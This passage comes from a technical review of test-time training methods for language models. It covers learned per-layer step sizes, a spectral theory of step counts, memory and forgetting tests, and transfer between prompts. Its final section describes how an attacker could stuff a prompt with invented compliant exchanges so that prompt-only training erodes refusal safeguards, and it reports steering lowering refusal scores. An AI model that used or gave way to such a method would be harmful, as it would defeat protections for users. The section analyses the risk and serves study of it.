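The smaller models differed in the same way on NQ-Open, the set of short factual questions. After five steps at the fixed rate, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's ROUGE-Lsum fell from 0.2766 to 0.0288, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rose from 0.1320 to 0.1495.

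### A learned step size for each layer

The remedy is a small network called ScaleNet, which decides how strongly to train each layer. Its input combines the average of the prompt's token vectors at the model's first layer, the same average at the last layer, the current step $k$ and the planned number of steps $K$. A hidden layer of 128 units turns these into one multiplier per layer, so that the update at layer $\ell$ becomes

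$$\phi_\ell^{(k+1)}=\phi_\ell^{(k)}-\eta\,s_\ell^{(k)}\,\nabla_{\phi_\ell}\left(-\log P(x;\Phi^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the adapter at that layer, $\eta$ is a base rate of 0.01 and $s_\ell^{(k)}$ is the multiplier. (In practice each layer has two multipliers, one for the query adapter and one for the value adapter.)

The multipliers cannot be negative. ScaleNet computes an unrestricted number $a$, then converts it to $e^a$ if $a$ is at most zero and to $1+a+a^2/2$ otherwise. An $a$ of 0 leaves the base rate unchanged, −3 cuts it to 5%, and +3 multiplies it by 8.5. The quadratic keeps large values of $a$ from producing the enormous rates that an exponential would.

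To train ScaleNet, the researchers adapted the model to a prompt for a random number of steps from zero to five, computed the NLL of the reference answer, and adjusted ScaleNet to lower it. Their update rule implies a simple gradient when there is only one step:

$$\frac{\partial\left(-\log P(y\mid x)\right)}{\partial s_\ell}=-\eta\,g_{x,\ell}^\top g_{y,\ell}$$

The two vectors are layer $\ell$'s part of the prompt gradient before the step and its part of the answer gradient after the step. Training therefore raises the multiplier where they point in similar directions and lowers it where they point in opposing directions. This is the cross-gradient condition applied to each layer separately, with the reference answer available.

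With several steps, a change to an early multiplier also changes the gradients at later steps. Tracking that effect requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute and which fast attention software often doesn't support. Xu and colleagues ignore the effect by treating each prompt gradient as a constant, so the final answer loss is the only signal from which ScaleNet can learn to take smaller steps.

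Both the problem and this shortcut are familiar from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly. MAML, a widely used method, finds starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. In *How to train your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) objected that sharing one learning rate across all parameters and steps forces researchers to search for a new rate on each dataset. They also noted that dropping second derivatives made MAML about three times as fast but could hurt its final accuracy, so they dropped them only for the first 50 passes through the training data.

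*Meta-Learning with Adaptive Hyperparameters* (2020) describes a method that sets new learning rates at every step from the current weights and gradients. ScaleNet doesn't receive the gradients, so it can't directly detect when the next update will be too large.

### How much the learned rates helped

With a separate learning rate for each layer and step, one step lowered the Llama model's NLL from 2.21 to 1.66, and four more gave no further improvement. Xu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first step across their experiments. ScaleNet's multipliers were also largest at that step and then shrank rapidly, as we would expect from the LoRA example, because the first step is naturally weaker than later ones.

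Qwen3-32B is an exception. One step achieved only 23% of its best improvement, and runs with two steps achieved 86%.

Choosing one rate per step for all layers prevented the collapse but brought little benefit. The Llama model's best NLL was 2.14, an improvement 13% as large as the one from layer-specific rates. For Qwen3-32B, the improvement was 32% as large. Most of the gain came from training some layers much more than others.

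The researchers call the per-step version a learned upper bound on hand-written schedules because it could reproduce any of them, but training isn't guaranteed to find a given schedule. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, five steps of this version cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ROUGE-Lsum, a word-overlap score, from 0.7722 to 0.5402. The fixed rate reached 0.7634, and a schedule of zeros would have kept the original score. ScaleNet is trained on NLL, which doesn't directly reward preserving ROUGE-Lsum.

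The learned multipliers follow no simple rule, such as favouring later layers or value adapters. Multipliers for neighbouring layers can differ by orders of magnitude at the same step, and several layers of Llama-3.2-3B consistently received very small updates. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, where most learned rates fell to nearly zero and a few important ones stayed high.

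### What 30,000 labelled examples could teach

Xu and colleagues trained ScaleNet on about 30,000 reference answers for each model-dataset pair, so the complete system needs a large supervised training phase before it can run without labels.

ScaleNet cannot store those answers and pass them to the model, because it supplies only multipliers and the direction of each update still comes from the prompt. It could have learned which layers tolerate large updates, and this might hold for many kinds of text.

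ScaleNet could also have learned the usual style of the answers. AdaptEval prompts share most of their boilerplate, so part of the gradient is similar for every prompt. If that shared part makes typical answers more probable when applied to certain layers, ScaleNet can amplify the update in those layers. The update would then work partly like ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset, and much of the gain would have little to do with the individual question.

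In one ablation, replacing each prompt's multipliers with averages over many prompts sometimes reduced performance. This is some evidence that ScaleNet responds to the prompt rather than having a purely fixed effect. However, AdaptEval mixes ten datasets, so ScaleNet might only need to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

The study does not include two useful comparisons. The first is a stricter test, which is to train the adapter on a different prompt from the same dataset and then answer the original question. Any remaining gain would have to come from what the prompts share. The second is to fine-tune one LoRA on the same 30,000 examples, since anyone able to train ScaleNet could do that instead.

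Xu and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring ScaleNet to a dataset may limit how well it transfers to very different tasks. They suggest training a larger network on more varied data.

### When the answer is in the prompt

The benefit also depended on the task. SQuAD prompts contain a Wikipedia passage and ask for an exact phrase from it. XSum prompts also include their source text. NQ-Open prompts don't, so the model has to recall the answer. The table gives ROUGE-Lsum after five steps for the two small instruction-tuned models.

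| Task and model | No adaptation | Fixed rate | Learned, per step | Learned, per layer and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1821 | 0.1780 | 0.1904 | 0.2090 |
| XSum, Qwen3-4B | 0.1700 | 0.1773 | 0.1864 | 0.2247 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7080 | 0.6532 | 0.7114 | 0.7353 |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B | 0.7722 | 0.7634 | 0.5402 | 0.8306 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2766 | 0.0288 | 0.2674 | 0.2507 |
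| NQ-Open, Qwen3-4B | 0.1320 | 0.1495 | 0.1041 | 0.1706 |

Layer-specific rates improved all four results on SQuAD and XSum. On NQ-Open they helped the Qwen model but lowered the Llama model's score from 0.2766 to 0.2507.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the information needed for the answer is in the prompt. SQuAD and XSum prompts contain most of it, whereas NQ-Open and AdaptEval prompts are more open and often require harder reasoning. In SQuAD, the adapter trains on text that includes the answer, but a question that asks who wrote a book doesn't contain the author's name.

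This explanation is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. With 300 prompts, the Llama model's score on NQ-Open fell by the equivalent of about eight fully correct answers, and its score on SQuAD rose by the same amount. The Qwen model improved on NQ-Open without a passage, so something else must also have helped.

Shorter answers may be one reason for the higher scores. When the reference has only two words, ROUGE-Lsum heavily penalises extra ones, so an update that stops the model from adding an explanation could raise the score without improving its recall. Style may also matter on XSum, because ScaleNet had trained on thousands of single-sentence BBC summaries.

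### Few-step training as a filter

*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) explains mathematically how many steps to take in a different setting that is easier to analyse. There, the prompt contains solved examples, and the model trains on its errors in predicting each example's answer from the other examples.

These errors are a mixture of patterns, some of which training corrects faster than others. Correcting a pattern is useful if it reflects something the model really got wrong, but if the pattern comes from mistakes in the example labels, correcting it teaches the model those mistakes. Even correcting a real error helps with the new question only if it changes the answer to that question.

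Formally, let $r$ be the vector of errors on $n$ examples. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows describe how each example's prediction responds to the trained parameters. For small updates, training depends on $K=\Phi\Phi^\top$, an $n\times n$ matrix. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are the patterns, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ set their speeds. After $T$ gradient steps with a scaled step size $\rho$, training has corrected the following share of pattern $i$:

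$$g_T(\lambda_i)=1-(1-\rho\lambda_i)^T$$

Wakayama calls this a spectral filter because it treats each pattern according to its eigenvalue. If the true error in a pattern has variance $\tau^2\lambda_i$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best share to correct is

$$g_*(\lambda_i)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here is an example with $\rho=0.1$, one fast pattern and one slow one:

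| | Fast pattern ($\lambda=5$) | Slow pattern ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after 1 step | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Corrected after 3 steps | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Corrected after 8 steps | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Best share, low noise ($\sigma^2/\tau^2=1$) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Best share, high noise ($\sigma^2/\tau^2=5$) | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With low noise, the fast pattern needs between two and three steps and the slow one about eight, so any single step count is a compromise. With high noise, one or two steps are best for both. A step count tuned on clean prompts would therefore be too high for noisy ones.

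The error that matters is the one on the new question $x$. Let $k_x$ measure how strongly the prediction for $x$ and the prediction for each example respond to the same parameters. The expected squared distance from the best possible correction is then

$$\sum_i(\tau^2\lambda_i+\sigma^2)\left(\frac{u_i^\top k_x}{\lambda_i}\right)^2\left(g_T(\lambda_i)-g_*(\lambda_i)\right)^2$$

for patterns with non-zero eigenvalues. If $u_i^\top k_x$ is zero, correcting pattern $i$ does nothing for the question, however much it improves the fit to the prompt.

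When only one pattern matters, the formula implies that training helps as long as it corrects less than twice the best share. For the slow pattern with high noise, that limit is 0.18. Three steps correct 0.14 and help a little, but four correct 0.19 and do harm.

### Letting the prompt decide when to stop

Wakayama proposes choosing $T$ by how well each value explains the errors on the prompt's examples. Leaving out constants, the score to minimise is

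$$\sum_i\left[-T\log(1-\rho\lambda_i)+\frac{(1-\rho\lambda_i)^T(u_i^\top r)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

The first term penalises long training because it grows with every step, while the second shrinks as training accounts for more of the error. For the fast pattern alone, the best score comes at three steps if the squared error is eight times the noise variance, and at zero steps if the two are equal.

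This calculation uses the examples' labels but not the answer to the new question. Wakayama proves that choosing $T$ this way does not seriously overfit the prompt errors, meaning that the score on the prompt reliably estimates its expected value. The theorem does not guarantee that this $T$ gives the best answer to the question.

The experiments tested distilgpt2, a small language model, on 2,000 tasks. Each prompt showed ten pairs of digits in which the second digit was the first plus a hidden shift, wrapping around after 9, and the model had to complete an eleventh pair. In some tasks, more than half of the second digits had been replaced at random. The mean squared error was 0.0747 without training, 0.0734 with eight training steps and 0.0719 with the better of two versions of the stopping rule. Always answering the middle value would give an error of about 0.102. The improvements are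 statistically significant but small. As the theory predicts, the rule chose fewer steps for noisy prompts.

A further test trained only selected attention heads. Choosing the heads based on the new question worked better than choosing them at random. When the test instead used the heads that best captured the examples, training often improved the fit to the prompt without improving the answer.

Wakayama repeated both tests on 50 sentiment classification tasks. The stopping rule lowered the squared error from 0.328 to 0.324, but always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25, so this result is little evidence of how the rule would affect a model that can do the task.

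### What carries over to an unlabelled prompt

The theory assumes solved examples and squared loss. Input perplexity minimisation uses neither, and its errors are in predicting the next token of the prompt. Wakayama shows how to write a single step for other losses but leaves the exact treatment of several steps and of training without labels to future work.

For one step, the theory's correction to the new answer is $\rho\,k_x^\top r$, an inner product between the prompt's gradient and the answer's. This is essentially the cross-gradient condition. Wakayama expects two lessons to hold more widely: the number of steps should depend on the prompt, and which parameters to train should depend on the question.

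The stopping rule is harder to transfer. It can separate consistent patterns from random noise, but an unlabelled prompt may contain consistent patterns that are irrelevant to the answer. If a user misspells a name ten times, a rule based on the prompt alone would favour learning the misspelling because it is consistent.

The theory also does not cover a collapse like that of Llama-3.3-70B, because it requires $\rho$ to be less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With $\rho\lambda=3$, which breaks this condition, the formula gives corrected shares of 3, −3 and 9 after one, two and three steps, so the error grows with each step. Training more layers can raise the largest eigenvalue but never lower it, so a rate that is safe for one layer may be unsafe for all of them together. The bound on the theory's approximation error also grows with the square of $\rho T$, so even five steps can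 fall outside the theory's range if they are large.

In the theory's terms, ScaleNet's multipliers change how much each layer contributes to $K$, which changes both the patterns and their speeds. Wakayama's method for choosing attention heads has a similar purpose. It needs solved examples in the prompt and a backward pass from the model's prediction for the new question, but no separate training set of reference answers.

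## What does the adapted model fail to retain or carry over?

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recall a fact from a conversation after the sentence stating it is removed but an adapter trained on that sentence is kept. They used 48 invented facts, such as the access code "lixume-235" for something called the novari-archive. For each fact, they took one training step on a rank-8 LoRA, removed the sentence and asked the model for the fact.

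| Model | Change in the sentence's NLL | Change in the correct answer's NLL | Codes recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.151 | −0.674 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.218 | −0.529 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.966 | −0.504 | 0 of 48 |

The update made both the sentence and the correct answer more probable, but no model produced a code. Rewording the question or asking it after a delay made no difference.

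One fairly typical fact shows how both results can hold. The NLL of the fact's code fell from 5.29 to 4.70. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the probability of a typical token in the code rose from about 0.5% to 0.9%. The model always picked its most probable token, so this increase was far too small to change the output. In the published examples, the model answered "1234567890" after the update.

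The researchers repeated the test on the smallest model with 24 user preferences and 24 procedures. The loss fell again, but the model followed none of the preferences or procedures. When the preference was written in the prompt, the model answered correctly 21 or 22 times out of 24. The procedures were harder even with the rule in the prompt, with 4 to 14 correct answers depending on the type of question, so failure on them is weaker evidence.

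### Tests of what a model has learned

Song, Chen and colleagues object to using lower loss as evidence that a model can remember facts about its users. Neighbouring passages share a topic, names and phrasing, so an update can improve predictions of the next passage without storing any fact that the model could retrieve later. They propose testing behaviour after the original text is gone:

- **Retrieval:** does the model give the fact when asked directly, including after a delay?
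- **Generalisation:** does it still do so when the question is reworded?
- **Locality:** do answers to unrelated questions stay the same?
- **Conflict:** after a correction, does the model give only the new fact?
- **Reset against stream:** how much comes from the latest text, and how much from updates that accumulated earlier?

They also want a comparison with simply storing the text and putting it back into the prompt.

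Locality turned out to matter a great deal when they trained Qwen3-1.7B for longer on each fact:

| Steps | Direct recall | Reworded recall | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

Sixteen steps produced real recall but ruined about 90% of the unrelated answers. Four steps did slightly more damage than one step and brought no benefit. The experiment did not test settings between four and sixteen steps, and one of these may work better. There may also be a way of training that protects other behaviour.

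In all 72 cases of the conflict test, the three models gave neither the old code nor the new one after one step on a correction. They had never learned the old code, so the test doesn't show whether a LoRA can overwrite a fact.

Storing the sentences as text worked much better in the simplest case. A keyword search found the right sentence all 48 times, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model then gave the right code. But when the researchers reworded the stored facts and added similar decoys, the search ranked a decoy first every time. It also ranked the outdated fact above the corrected one in all 24 conflicts. Text memory therefore needs a better search method and a rule for discarding old entries.

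These results don't count against SLOT, TLM or the layer-wise method at the task they were designed for, because the prompt stays in view while the model answers. They do count against treating the adapter as a memory. In an audit of 24 papers, Song, Chen and colleagues classed TLM's results as evidence of adaptation to a domain, the lowest of three levels. Six benchmarks tested the kind of lasting, usable memory that the top level requires, but none of the training methods had shown it. (One person did all the classifying, and several papers fell on the boundary between the lower two levels.)

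### Forgetting when the adapter stays

An adapter kept across inputs can also damage abilities the model already had. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from their four specialist fields, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, and tested both versions on GSM8K's maths problems. The LoRA version kept more of the model's original ability, which they attribute to LoRA training only a small set of parameters.

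LoRA may have forgotten less simply because it changed the model less, so the comparison would be more convincing if both versions had improved equally on the specialist questions. A maths test also can't show whether adapting to finance harms what the model learned from medicine. Hu and colleagues leave continuous adaptation across fields to future work.

Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in place, because the model runs on $W+BA$. In the 16-step experiment, a frozen model with a rank-8 LoRA still lost most of its unrelated answers. Removing the adapter reverses the damage.

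Forgetting also occurs with other training signals. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B without labels on competition maths, then general knowledge, then medical exam questions. The training signal was a majority vote among the model's own answers. Maths scores declined after training moved on to the other subjects. Their own method, which takes votes from many slightly altered copies of the model and penalises drifting too far from the original, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

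### What resetting gives up

Adapt-and-reset carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so it avoids cumulative forgetting and keeps one user's information out of another user's conversation. Song, Chen and colleagues suggest testing for such leaks whenever several users share an adapted model.

The model also loses useful learning between prompts. If a lawyer asks twenty questions about the same contract, the method trains twenty adapters from scratch. Xu and colleagues therefore allow each prompt to contain the full context of the task, since the method has no memory of earlier prompts.

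In a small experiment, *Beyond Perplexity* split each of 32 passages of continuous text into three parts and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the first. One step lowered the NLL of that part by 0.636 but the NLL of the next part by only 0.063, so about a tenth of the improvement carried over. When updates accumulated, the NLL of the next part fell by 0.384, about six times as much, so most of that gain came from earlier updates.

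This is close to the prequential check for a single prompt described earlier, except that the training text was a passage rather than a user's question. It suggests that a large drop in a prompt's perplexity can overstate what the model has learned, even about the rest of the same document.

Another option is to carry lessons forward as text. In Zheng and colleagues' main method, a frozen model answers each question and several rewordings of it, compares a majority answer with a minority one, and writes a rule about the difference. For a problem about Henry and three friends sharing pizzas, one rule is to count everyone mentioned, and another is not to divide by the number of friends alone. The program retrieves relevant rules for later questions.

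A person can read such a rule and delete it if it is wrong, which is much harder with a set of weights. But when the majority answer is wrong, the method stores bad advice. It also has to generate several answers per question.

### Does an update help with other prompts?

The cross-gradient argument extends naturally from one prompt to another. Suppose the program trains on prompt $x$ and then answers a different prompt $x'$, whose correct answer is $y'$. For a small plain gradient step, the change in the answer's log probability is approximately

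$$\eta\,g_x^\top g_{y'}$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient from the first prompt and $g_{y'}$ the gradient from the second prompt's answer. This is more likely to be positive when the prompts share a template, a subject or a style of answer.

TLM's online experiment is the most direct evidence of such transfer, because training on earlier questions improved later answers in all four fields. But each of those adapters had learned from many questions. Neither the SLOT paper nor Xu and colleagues tested whether an adapter trained on one question helps with another. The layer-wise study states a limit on transfer, but it applies to the step-size network, which the researchers tailored to each dataset, and not to the adapters.

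Across tasks, the best evidence is still the experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues, whose broad gains took 150,000 varied prompts.

Hao and colleagues measured transfer more systematically for majority-vote training (TTRL). The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, before and after training, on new questions from the benchmark it trained on and on two other benchmarks in the same subject.

| Subject and training benchmark | New questions, same benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark |
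|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 55.0 → 70.0 | AMC23: 24.1 → 45.8 | AIME25: 10.0 → 13.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.0 → 67.5 | ARC-Challenge: 88.0 → 90.0 | GPQA Diamond: 33.8 → 35.4 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 52.0 → 51.0 | MedMCQA: 55.5 → 58.0 | PubMedQA: 67.0 → 62.5 |

Maths training carried over well, while the effects in the other two subjects were small and mixed. This is probably because maths problems call for the same habits, such as writing out the working and giving the answer in the expected form. Learning to answer one medical question may not help much with a question about a different disease. If prompt-only training works mainly by eliciting shared habits like these, it could transfer in the same way.

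*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that a steering vector optimised for one task can be useless or harmful on another, even in the same domain. Its method combines several existing vectors and penalises any combination that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This check needs a few labelled examples, so a program with only an unlabelled prompt could not apply it.

### Everything in the prompt is a target

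A prompt can contain a question, instructions, a quoted email, a spelling mistake and a page footer. Input perplexity minimisation treats them all alike.

Minimising the perplexity of an instruction does not train the model to follow it. The NQ-Open prompts used by Xu and colleagues include the sentence "Output only the answer." The update makes that sentence more probable as text, but the loss does not reward a short reply. Under SLOT, an instruction such as "Do not mention refunds" could even make the model more likely to mention them. If the prompt uses "refunds" more often than the model predicted, the update will tend to raise the word's score throughout the answer.

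Mistakes can affect the training more than correct text does. At each position, the gradient pushes up the score of the token that occurred by one minus its probability. If the model gives a correctly spelled word a probability of 0.6, the push is 0.4. If the user types a misspelling with a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, about two and a half times as large. The push is also usually larger for a false premise than for a true one, because the model usually gives the false one a lower probability.

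TLM's weighting amplifies this between prompts. Under its formula, a question with a perplexity of 200 contributes 25 times as much as a similar question with a perplexity of 40, before the optimiser normalises the step. Perplexity alone can't distinguish unfamiliar language worth learning from noise. The first question might be full of valuable medical terms or be a garbled copy of an error log. Dialects and slang, which Hu and colleagues want the model to adapt to, also have high perplexity when the model has rarely seen them.

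Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report results for prompts with deliberately added mistakes or distracting passages. The closest test is SQuAD, where most of each passage is irrelevant to its question. Fixed-rate updates lowered both small models' scores on SQuAD, but rates learned separately for each layer raised them, so irrelevant text does not necessarily make the update harmful.

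A proper test would give the frozen and adapted models the same distraction, because distractions can hurt both. Suppose the frozen model's accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, and the adapted model's from 73% to 65%. Adaptation still helps, but its benefit has shrunk from three points to one. A reader who compared only the adapted model's two scores would wrongly attribute the whole eight-point drop to the update.

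### Side effects on other behaviour

TLM mostly improves measured performance on general instructions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROUGE-Lsum rose from 0.3752 to 0.4274 on Alpaca-GPT4 and from 0.2608 to 0.2932 on InstructionWild. However, ROUGE-Lsum measures word overlap, which doesn't show whether a reply followed a particular instruction. On Dolly, two of the four models improved on ROUGE-Lsum but scored worse on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. Chatterjee and colleagues found gains on IFEval, which tests instruction-following directly, but they trained on large sets of prompts.

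A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Neither the TLM paper nor the layer-wise study measures calibration. SLOT could disturb it. If the shift multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by 1.8, a model that was correctly undecided at 50% will give "yes" a probability of 64%, although it has learned nothing about the answer.

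Updates can also affect trained safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) raises this concern about test-time training in general. In prompt-only training, whoever writes the prompt also writes the training data, so an attacker could fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The update would make that text more probable. Resetting the model afterwards would protect later users but would not prevent a harmful answer to the attacker's prompt.

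Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested refusals, so the size of this risk for their methods is unknown. Results for steering vectors suggest that it could vary greatly between models. Han and colleagues found that a standard steering method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a refusal test from 80.5 to 61.3. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by less than two points and raised a Mistral model's by about two.
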